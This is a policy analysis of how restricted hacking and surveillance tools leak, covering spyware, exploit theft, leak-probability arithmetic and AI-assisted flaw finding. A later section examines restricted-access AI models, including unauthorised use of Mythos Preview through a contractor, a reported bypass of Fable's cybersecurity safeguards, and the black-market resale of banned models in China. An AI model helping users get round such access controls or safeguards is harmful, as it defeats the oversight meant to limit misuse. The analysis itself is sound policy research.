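The Pall Mall Process published its first product, a voluntary code for governments, in April 2025. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) recommends that officials license each export for one named user and one lawful purpose, and consider the risks of repression and diversion. It also recommends that governments look into excluding irresponsible vendors from public contracts and arranging independent oversight of their own agencies, and that they share good practice so that vendors have less reason to move to a laxer country. Many provisions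 begin with "exploring opportunities", which commits governments to very little.

Twenty-seven countries have signed. On 11 November 2026 the process added guidelines for companies. Companies should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk under these guidelines. Delegates from 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Italy, Germany and Japan. The guidelines carry no penalties, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). Governments would have to press companies to comply through their purchasing and licensing decisions.

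Krapiva told Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, that the final text contains no mandatory kill switch. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, said the process also lacks a clear way to track what countries do at home. Without such tracking, even supporters can't identify a contract that somebody refused because of the code.

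Another weakness of the Pall Mall code is its membership. Most of the companies in one large survey of the industry operate from Israel, India and Italy, but only Italy had signed the code when Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* examined the list. Most signatories already had strong oversight, and fewer than half used commercial surveillance tools. The code also defers to domestic law, so a government can criminalise protest and then lawfully spy on protesters. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) argues for a binding, enforceable framework instead.

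The case for the voluntary approach is that a treaty would take far longer and the countries that matter most would not join. Britain and France have at least persuaded the United States, which in 2024 preferred its own sanctions and a separate joint statement, to endorse the same text. Critics can also quote that text against a government that has signed it. The company guidelines are less than a month old, too new to call a failure, but the 2025 code is a year and a half old and nobody has documented a change in behaviour because of it.

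### Patches, warnings and Lockdown Mode

Technical defences work regardless of how a tool leaked. Fixing the flaw that an exploit relies on makes the exploit less useful to everyone who has it, including approved users. Licensing doesn't affect an exploit that an employee has already stolen, and sentencing Peter Williams to seven years in prison didn't bring back what he had sold.

After the Serbian investigation, Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab told Starks that Apple's updates had broken the exploit behind the Pegasus infection. Such direct evidence of cause and effect is rare for the other controls. Updates also limited the thieves in the Coruna case, who by the end of 2025 could reach only phones that were almost two years out of date.

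Patching has two well-known limits. Many people don't install updates, as the estimate of 220 million or more iPhones exposed to DarkSword shows. And a vendor with enough money will find another flaw. Researchers first detected Pegasus in 2016, in an attempt to infect the phone of the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor, and it still works after ten years of fixes. Each fix forces whoever was using the flaw to pay for a replacement, which matters more to a thief with a second-hand kit than to NSO, the company that makes Pegasus.

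Apple and WhatsApp warn users when they detect a likely spyware attack, and a user who then takes the phone to an expert may expose the whole operation. The Serbian investigation followed warnings from Apple, and the Italian one followed warnings from WhatsApp. In Serbia the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group, found at least 14 targets in the months around the March 2026 local elections, including a member of parliament. In October Citizen Lab identified another target, Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, whose phone had been hacked with Pegasus. Apple had also warned Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor (The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026)).

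Exposure set off most of the other controls. Paragon's break with Italy and WhatsApp's lawsuit both began when somebody outside the buying government detected an attack. It is less clear that exposure deters anyone. Researchers and journalists have reported on spyware in Serbia repeatedly since 2024, and SHARE called the 2026 wave the largest yet. Better detection might partly explain the size of that wave, but the repeated reporting does not appear to have deterred the government.

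Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 for the small number of people who expect a serious attack. It blocks most kinds of message attachment and turns off some features of web pages, which removes many of the places where an exploit can enter. In 2023 Citizen Lab found that Lockdown Mode had alerted some targets to a Pegasus attack as it happened. Google found that the Coruna exploit kit stops running if the phone has Lockdown Mode on. The kit's developers may have known that the attack would fail, or they may have wanted to avoid people who would notice it, but the user benefits in either case. Lockdown Mode also makes the phone less convenient, so it protects only people who already suspect that they are targets.

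### Did the market shrink or scatter?

On an optimistic reading, the decline of the best-known vendors suggests that the controls had an effect. Hacking Team lost its independence, FinFisher became insolvent, QuaDream reportedly closed, and NSO, which had carried half a billion dollars of debt, became cheap enough for a group of investors to buy. New entrants now know that they could face American sanctions and lawsuits. The pressure may also have kept some respectable investors and engineers away, though nobody can count how many.

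Pessimists point out that governments that lost one supplier found others, and that Hacking Team came back as Memento Labs. The Atlantic Council mapped 435 entities in 42 countries in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024). That total includes investors and holding companies as well as vendors, so it isn't a count of spyware makers, but it gives some idea of how many places the trade can move to under pressure. Recorded Future (2025) expects vendors to specialise by region and to keep using complex corporate structures to avoid sanctions.

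The same company predicts that the industry will split between vendors that accept the rules in order to sell to Pall Mall countries and vendors that serve governments that want no rules. It estimates that 63% of the countries that use these tools have limited oversight of surveillance, so the second group would have plenty of customers. A split could still be an improvement if the best exploits stayed on the regulated side, but brokers sell to both sides, as the Trenchant case showed.

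Neither reading can be tested properly, because nobody knows how many people governments target each year. Recorded Future's figure of more than 80 buyer countries is higher than Carnegie's 74, but the two used different methods, so the difference doesn't prove growth. Even if the market did grow, it might have grown faster without sanctions. There is evidence that pressure on named companies hurt those companies, but little sign that it reduced the number of governments willing to buy.

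### Ranking the controls

This section orders the controls by how strong the evidence is that each one changed what someone did or could do, not by how much good it did.

| Rank | Control | Main route it targets | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patches | Theft, resale and misuse of exploits | Direct: the exploit stops working on updated phones |
| 2 | Warnings to victims | Misuse by approved users | Direct for exposing abuse; weak for deterring it |
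| 3 | Vendor cut-offs | Misuse by approved users | Direct for losing one product; Serbia's abuses continued |
| 4 | Lawsuits and injunctions | Misuse, through the vendor | Clear legal result; no proof either way of compliance |
| 5 | US blacklisting and the executive order | Misuse, through the vendor's income | Good for financial harm and one delayed purchase; none for less misuse |
| 6 | Sanctions on Intellexa | Misuse and diversion | Correlation only, using a measure that concealment can distort |
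| 7 | Export controls | Diversion and sales to abusive states | A few prosecutions and closures; refusals stay secret |
| 8 | Voluntary codes | All routes | No documented change so far |

Vendor cut-offs and lawsuits could reasonably swap places in this ranking. A cut-off takes effect at once but requires a willing vendor, while an injunction also binds an unwilling one. Lawsuits would rank higher if the appeals court upholds the injunction and WhatsApp finds a way to prove breaches without revealing its methods.

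Export controls may be much more effective than their rank suggests. A refused licence leaves no victim, no infected phone and usually no public record, so export controls could be the most effective control ranked here and still appear to do little. Israel could settle much of the question by publishing how many licence applications it refused before and after it shortened its list of approved countries.

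## What can known leaks tell us about how often restricted tools leak?

The known cases don't show that restricted tools usually leak, even though nearly every one described so far has leaked in some way. Suppose a hundred companies sell restricted lock openers and ten of them lose handsets to burglars. If newspapers cover only those ten, readers will hear only of companies that had leaks. To calculate a leak rate, we would need both the number of restricted tools and the number that leaked, and nobody has published either.

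### Which way the record is biased

Choosing cases because they leaked makes leaks look more common than they are. Correcting for this would require a full list of restricted tools, but Korzak (2026), in *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware*, finds that the spyware market is opaque about its vendors, buyers, users and export decisions. Even its annual revenue is guesswork. The Atlantic Council has mapped 435 entities, not all of them vendors, which suggests that many firms never appear in reports of leaks. The lack of a total doesn't itself bias the estimate, but it prevents anyone from measuring how much the choice of cases inflates it.

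Undiscovered leaks, by contrast, make restricted tools seem to leak less often than they do. Trenchant took two and a half years to notice a leak, and Sophia's tracking could easily have stayed hidden. We have no reason to expect undiscovered leaks to cancel out the missing cases in which tools did not leak.

Known leaks are also probably more serious than the average leak, because serious leaks get more publicity. A list of phone numbers that includes three presidents makes news around the world, while a detective who lends a colleague his password usually doesn't, so many minor leaks are missing from the record.

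For hosted police services, the undercount is probably the larger error, because agencies that audited their officers in 2026 kept finding new offenders. For exploits and complete spyware systems, it is hard to say which error is larger.

### Tools with no known leak

The best counterexample would be a restricted tool that many customers had used for years without a leak by any route. None of the tools described so far qualifies, which is unsurprising because they were included for having leaked. But several have no publicly known leak by one of the routes. In the ten years since researchers first detected Pegasus, there has been no well-documented case of an outsider running a stolen copy of the whole system. Nobody is known to have stolen Clearview's database, and no known fraud case involved a police cell-site simulator.

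A tool can go ten years without a known leak and still have a high risk of leaking each year. If that risk were 26%, the tool would have about a 5% chance of avoiding a leak for ten years. By the usual statistical standard, such a record therefore can't rule out a yearly risk as high as one in four. If only half of all leaks came to light, ten years without a known leak couldn't rule out a yearly risk of about one in two.

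The lack of reports is much better evidence against a public release than against a private sale. When a hacker published Hacking Team's archive, criminals were using its exploits within days, so a similar release of Pegasus would almost certainly have become known, but a sale to one careful intelligence service might have stayed secret.

### A simple model of many holders

Even without a measured rate, some arithmetic shows why the number of holders matters. Suppose each of N holders has a probability p of leaking the tool in any year, and one holder's leak makes no difference to another's. A single holder gets through a year without leaking with probability 1 − p, so all of them get through T years with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

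1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

Suppose p, the chance of a leak from any one holder in a given year, is 0.5%, a number chosen only for illustration. In one year, 40 holders have about an 18% chance of at least one leak, while 2,000 holders are almost certain to have one. Over five years, the chance for the 40 holders rises to about 63%.

In the larger group, 99.5% of holders keep the tool safe in a typical year, but it still leaks. So even if widely sold tools usually leak, tools with a few dozen holders might not. If better vetting made all 2,000 holders ten times as careful, the chance of a leak in a year would still be 63%.

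Real leaks are not independent. Holders may rely on the same vendor, reseller or software. If the 40 holders could leak only through a shared supplier with a 0.5% chance of failing each year, the annual chance of any leak would fall from 18% to 0.5%, but a failure would expose every holder at once. Holders also influence one another, as when members of a task force get used to sharing a login. They also differ in how risky they are. A vendor that has already sold to the most careful governments can grow only by selling to less careful ones, so p may rise with N.

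The chance of at least one leak matters most for a tool that people can copy, because the first thief can supply everyone else. For a hosted service that people use through accounts, the number of leaks and how long each one lasts matter more. With 2,000 account holders and the same p, about ten accounts would leak each year. If the host closed each leaked account after a month, fewer than one outsider would be using the service at a time, on average. If an exploit kit leaked ten times instead, any number of people could have copies, and nobody could revoke them.

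### When outsiders find the same flaw

The formula leaves out the risk that people who never had the tool will build their own. For exploits, this risk depends on how often two parties independently find the same software flaw. Two research teams tried to measure that rate in 2017.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US research organisation RAND, uses records of 207 exploits that a private research group developed between 2002 and 2016. Exploits did not have to leak to be included, so the data are a rare exception to the selection problem. According to Clary's summary in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (2017), outsiders had a 5.7% chance of independently discovering a given flaw within a year, and less than a 1% chance within 90 days. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public. About a quarter of the flaws lasted 9.5 years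 on average, according to Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power*.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates using a different kind of data. It counted how often two different parties had reported the same serious flaw to the makers of four widely used pieces of software. The overall rate was 12.7% (340 of 2,679 flaws). Rates ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, to 21.9% for Android, with the Chrome browser at 10.8%. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

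The estimate for Chrome changed several times. In the original July version, Herr and colleagues reported a rate of 12.57% within 60 days. The security researcher Dave Aitel checked the 468 Chrome records behind that figure. In *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), he wrote that most of the "duplicates" came from Google's automated testing system reporting the same flaw repeatedly, and that perhaps 45 were real. Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the error in *What You See Is What You Get* and withdrew a claim about how many of the flaws held by the NSA others would find. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) gave an interim figure of 6.2%. The final 10.8% came from checking the records by hand and adding newly accessible ones. Because the estimate changes so much with the counting rules, it supports only a rough range.

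The remaining gap between the two studies comes mostly from what they measured. RAND's exploits came from specialists who had turned each flaw into a working attack, while the Harvard team's sample included flaws reported by anyone. Easier flaws probably attract more finders. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, told the Harvard team that people rediscovered its most severe flaws 16.9% of the time and its next most severe 28.1% of the time.

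The Harvard method may undercount rediscoveries, because software makers often fix a flaw soon after the first report, which leaves little time for a second. It also counts some discoveries as independent that weren't, because researchers follow one another's work, and this pushes the count up. RAND's figure is the better guide to a stock of exploits like Trenchant's, though some in the trade thought it too optimistic. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average exploit lasted closer to one year, but Exodus benefits if customers expect to need replacements.

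Neither study could count spies who found a flaw and told nobody. Most of the rediscoveries the studies counted probably led to a fix, which ends the approved users' monopoly by making the exploit useless rather than by giving it to others.

### What AI has changed

Both studies predate AI systems that find flaws in large numbers. Willy Tarreau, a developer of the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, described the change in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). The kernel's security team used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct. It also gets duplicate reports of bugs from different people every day, "something that never happened before".

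Other developers described the same thing in an email discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaw within the few days it takes to fix it. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people reported "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws more than once. *Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, now requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at about the same time, often on the same day.

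Controlled tests give more mixed results. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten cheap AI models on 95 flaws that their company's own AI had already found. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts. But the researchers told each model which files to examine, which removes much of the work, and they tested only flaws that an AI could find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) also gave models the right file, but tested them on six flaws publicly linked to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

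The most direct evidence against widespread overlap comes from a test by the security company Echo, reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026). Three leading models searched the same three open-source projects and found 121 distinct issues. Only one issue was found by all three models, and 100 were found by only one model each.

These results can be consistent with what the Linux developers see. Echo compared three models, while a great many people search Linux for flaws. If each of 50 other searchers had a 3% chance of finding a particular flaw, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them found it. Simecek and colleagues also found that the same model often finds different flaws when it repeats a search, so people who keep searching will find more of the same flaws as each other than a single comparison suggests.

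AI may also reduce what an outsider needs to steal. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before a fix was public. A dishonest employee might therefore only need to tell an outsider where to look, rather than copy an exploit.

RAND's 5.7% is probably too low now, at least for software with public source code, which most of the new evidence is about. It is less clear how much the risk has grown for exploits against closed systems, and nobody has published a study like RAND's on a private stock of exploits from 2026.

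### The cases side by side

The release dates of most of these tools aren't public. For those tools, the third column gives the date of the earliest known leak instead of an interval.

| Case | Route | Time to first known leak | Outsiders reached | Revocable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Misuse by approved users | By 2016 | None needed; over 1,000 people identified on a target list | Yes, by disconnecting the customer |
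| Predator in Greece | Misuse or diversion, disputed | By 2020 | Disputed; 87 phones in the trial | Unclear |
| Graphite in Italy | Misuse, disputed | Before the 2025 warnings | None proven | Yes; the contract ended |
| Cellebrite in Serbia | Misuse by approved users | By December 2024 | None needed | Yes; the vendor stopped the customers' use |
| Altamides | Diversion | By about 2012 | An investigations firm and its clients | Unclear |
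| Trenchant's exploits | Theft, then resale | By April 2022 | At least two brokers | No |
| Coruna | Unclear | By summer 2025 | At least two groups | No, but updates block it |
| DarkSword | Unclear, then public leak | Under five months from first known attack to public leak | Seven or eight groups by August 2026 | No, but updates block it |
| Hacking Team's archive | Theft | July 2015 | Anyone who downloaded it | No |
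| NSA exploits | Unclear | By August 2016 | Anyone who downloaded them | No, but updates block the one behind WannaCry |
| Cell-site simulators | Independent replication | 2010, two years before the US sales rule | Fraudsters in at least 25 countries or territories | No |
| Indian interception equipment | Bought before the restriction | Before 2010 | At least four private firms | Only if owners surrender it |
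| Clearview AI | Private accounts, some before any police-only rule | About a year after development | Over 200 companies, plus investors and friends | Yes |
| FindFace and PimEyes | Independent replication | Under five years after Google said it had withheld its own | Half a million FindFace users in two months | Only by the operators |
| Moscow's cameras | Misuse, or shared or stolen access | By 2020 | At least one buyer | Yes |
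| Phone-location lookups | Misuse and diversion | By 2017 | Bail bond firms and a bounty hunter | Yes |
| Flock | Misuse and shared access | By 2024 | Federal and out-of-state agencies | Yes |
| Emergency data requests | Stolen access | By 2024 | Unknown | Yes for the mailbox, no for data already sent |
| Built-in wiretaps | Intrusion into the host | 2004 in Greece | Two hacking groups | Yes, by removing the intruders |

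The number of rows for each route mostly reflects where journalists and investigators looked, so we can't use it to tell which route is most common. The last column, on whether anyone can revoke access, is more reliable. Revocability depends on how the tool works, so the same pattern would probably hold for tools that never made the news.

### How a restriction that leaks can still help

Suppose a phone-hacking tool works for 24 months, until most people have installed a fix. If its maker sells it openly, 1,000 criminal groups buy it at once and each harms ten people a month, for a total of 240,000 victims. If the maker sells only to 40 government agencies, the tool stays with them for 18 months and then leaks to 50 criminal groups, which harm 3,000 people at the same rate over the remaining six months.

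The agencies may also misuse the tool. If each wrongly targets five people a month, they add 4,800 victims whether or not the tool is restricted. The total is then 244,800 victims with open sale and 7,800 with the restriction. The restriction would ordinarily be called a failure, yet it prevents about 97% of the harm. The agencies, which the restriction allows to use the tool, target more than half of the remaining victims.

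These numbers are invented, but changing them shows where the benefit comes from. If the tool leaked publicly after 18 months and all 1,000 groups used it, there would be 64,800 victims, so delay alone would prevent nearly three-quarters of the harm. The rest of the benefit came from the leak reaching fewer groups, which depends partly on price. One of Williams's contracts was worth $2 million, more than most thieves could pay, while anyone could get the leaked DarkSword code for free.

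Open sale could shorten the tool's life, because the phone maker could buy a copy and fix the flaws. If that cut the 24 months to six, open sale would harm about 61,000 people. Restricting the tool would still harm far fewer people, but the difference would be much smaller, and a restricted tool that stays secret might keep working for longer than 24 months.

Delay also helps little unless somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. Updated iPhones were safe from Coruna by the time thieves used it. But when fraudsters began using fake masts, many phones could still connect to them, and the photographs that face search tools rely on stayed online.

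Defenders may have less time to fix flaws before attackers use them. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports data from the security company VulnCheck showing that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from disclosure to first confirmed use fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. But of the 1,061 flaws VulnCheck counted as found with AI help in the first half of 2026, it has so far confirmed attacks on 14, about the same rate as for other flaws.

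## What has happened to AI models offered only to approved users?

In April 2026, members of a private online group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had offered the model to only about fifty organisations because it was so good at hacking. The group could use the model, but there is no sign that they took a copy. Resellers also sell people in China access to American models that the developers don't offer there.

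### How approved access works

Anthropic releases its strongest model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any paying customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a question, a less capable model often answers it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

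For security work, the way to get Mythos is a scheme with three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
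| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration number. For Red Team Access, they need evidence that they do red-team work, such as a testing accreditation or a redacted report from an earlier job. They must also have security measures, including background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic asks applicants to attest to these, so this part of the check depends on their honesty.

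The programme doesn't allow a security firm with access to let its clients use the model. The firm can apply for permission to use the model in its work for clients, but they receive only finished results that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that would let a firm's customers query the model themselves. T-Mobile, by contrast, sold location data through layers of resellers and lost track of who was buying it.

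Members must let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, and by default people at the company can review whatever its automatic checks flag. However, organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping any record. Anthropic is also preparing a system in which automatic checks run on records that stay on the customer's infrastructure. Spyware vendors have a similar problem with customers that insist on privacy, though Anthropic at least runs the model itself.

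Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its permitted number of users, all of its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for businesses and security professionals. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI soon added tiers for people willing to verify more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief reported that the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model with fewer restrictions on security work.

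An organisation applying to join must describe how it will use the models, and the person applying must show a government-issued identity document. OpenAI allows only defensive and authorised work. Customers can give access only to their own staff who need it, and can't share or sell it without written consent. They must report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. They also have a financial reason to guard their logins. If someone else suffers a loss because a customer's credentials were used in breach of these terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

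OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend or end access whenever it thinks this necessary, without a refund. They don't specify what it logs. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI may restrict some capabilities for customers whose use it can't see. OpenAI concedes that its checks won't prevent every misuse.

Both companies check identity more carefully than Clearview did when it gave free trials to anyone with a police email address. But an identity check doesn't show what someone will do with the model, and the officers who used Flock to track their former partners would have passed one.

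### The Mythos Preview breach

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

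The breach unfolded over the next two weeks:

- **7 April:** A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped.
- **7 to 21 April:** The group used the model regularly.
- **21 April:** Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".
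- **23 April:** The group still had access, according to Bloomberg's reporting as retold by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

The evidence that outsiders gained access to Mythos is fairly strong. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents, but the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The evidence that they did no harm is weaker, because they said themselves that they were curious and had not used the model for cyberattacks, and they would have had reason to say so even if it were false.

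Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. That statement covers how far the intruders got into Anthropic's computers, but not what they asked the model to do. A log of their requests could show this, if the contractor's environment kept one.

Anthropic's wording also suggests that it learned of the breach from Bloomberg, though it may have known earlier and said nothing. If it did learn from Bloomberg, the company hosting the model failed to notice two weeks of regular use by outsiders. The same thing happened with Securus and Flock, where outsiders exposed abuses that those companies could have found in their own records.

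This was shared or stolen access, because the group used the model through a contractor without holding a copy. The leak was also unusually quick, coming on the first day. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The number of people with access matters, but it doesn't fully explain the speed. If 2,000 people had access and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the same illustrative rate as before, the chance of a leak on any given day would be only about 3%.

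Either these holders were much riskier than that, or most of the risk came at the launch. The second explanation fits what is known about the group, whose forum existed to find out about unreleased AI models. Such people learn from an announcement that there is something to look for. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, and no leak from that period is publicly known. A developer might therefore need its tightest monitoring on the day of the announcement, when its partners and contractors have had the least practice with the new rules.

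Lindner went further and argued that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. That doesn't follow, because the group had help from someone who worked for a contractor, and a foreign intelligence service may not have had similar help. But nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that China got in.

The restriction still seems to have achieved a good deal compared with a general release. On the day Bloomberg published its report, Mozilla said it had used the preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on 7 April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time. Instead, as far as is publicly known, a small group had it for two weeks and did nothing very harmful with it.

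### The June export order

The US government caused the next interruption. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Three days later the government sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

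Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so if members of the public could get around Fable's safeguards, they would have much of what Anthropic offered only to vetted users.

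Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked hacking abilities in general. The company admitted that no developer can yet make perfect safeguards and that someone will probably find such a method eventually. It relies on making bypasses difficult and catching them quickly, which is why it keeps Fable users' data for 30 days.

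Anthropic said the order was out of proportion to the problem. But the government had just withdrawn Anthropic's own product, so the company had a stake in the dispute, and the government had given its evidence only verbally. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent legal process, but that this order didn't meet that standard.

The order also didn't fit the problem very well. Export controls are designed to keep technology from being diverted to foreigners, while a bypass of the safeguards would work equally well for an American. Cutting off foreign users reduces the number of people who might try a bypass, but it also cuts off foreign defenders.

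Some users kept access to a restricted model throughout. The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but apparently not the older Mythos Preview, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 200 organisations had been approved for the preview by then. Several told Bloomberg that they could still use it, but only the network company Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos confirmed this publicly.

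Constantin and heise online report that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to the model, while Outlook Business reports that it was invited but never gained access. In either case, ENISA went without the model while at least two American companies kept it.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June a set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Anthropic Gets US Government's Permission To Redeploy Its Mythos Cybersecurity AI Model* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic needed the government's permission even for this limited return. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had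 "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The episode shows that a host can withdraw its tool completely. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for everyone, even though it described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But it couldn't separate the users the order covered from everyone else, so American hospitals and banks that were using the models to find flaws would have lost them too. A developer that wants to cut off only some users needs to know more about its users before such an order arrives.

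### From fifty organisations to individual researchers

The group of approved users grew quickly. On 2 June, six weeks after the breach became public, Anthropic added 150 organisations to the original fifty or so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). They included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. In August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through its own security product and said partners' tools would soon offer it too, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

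On 6 October Anthropic introduced the three tiers and let individual researchers apply. On 30 November it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector through an Amazon cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Mythos was at first offered to a few dozen organisations. About six months later, a freelancer who looks for security flaws could apply for it with a passport and a description of their work.

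Anthropic chose to give more users access to Mythos, and an individual's version blocks more than a professional attack-testing team's, so this isn't leakage. Shevlane's scheme was also supposed to allow this kind of gradual change. The early partners had several months to fix flaws before the wider group got access, so a leak in October would probably have done less damage than one in April, at least in the software they had checked.

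Even so, every new user adds some risk. The first users were large companies with security departments, while the newer ones include individuals working alone at home. Anthropic has responded by tightening its login rules. From 15 December 2026, it will require even users in the lowest tier to log in with a method that resists phishing, and it will no longer allow long-lived access keys. Flock's experience with stolen passwords suggests the login requirement is sensible, although it wouldn't stop an approved user who willingly ran a search for a friend.

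A public model has overtaken a restricted one. On a test of hacking ability in Anthropic's published results, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, which any customer can use, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.2 has since scored 76.3%. Anthropic's vetting therefore limits access to a given level of capability only until one of its public models reaches it. After that, preventing misuse depends mostly on the public model's safeguards, which apply to far more people.

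### Resold access in China

American developers also restrict their ordinary models by country. They ban the use of Claude and ChatGPT in China, but *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to them. The resellers advertise openly and pass each customer's requests on to the American service. The customer never gets a copy of the model or an account with its developer.

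This is diversion, one of the five routes, like the resale of phone locations to a bounty hunter. A reseller is harder to spot than an ordinary customer who breaks the rules, because the reseller's log contains many people's requests and may look like a busy company's log.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied unofficial services of this kind in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). Among papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that sent requests to commercial language models, 21 of which used at least one unofficial service. They then searched public code for the same services and repeated the process until they found no new ones.

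The study identified 17 services that researchers had used in 187 papers, most of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some of the models are unavailable. Individuals who didn't properly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. Four had shut down by the time the study came out, so customers who had paid in advance could easily have lost their money.

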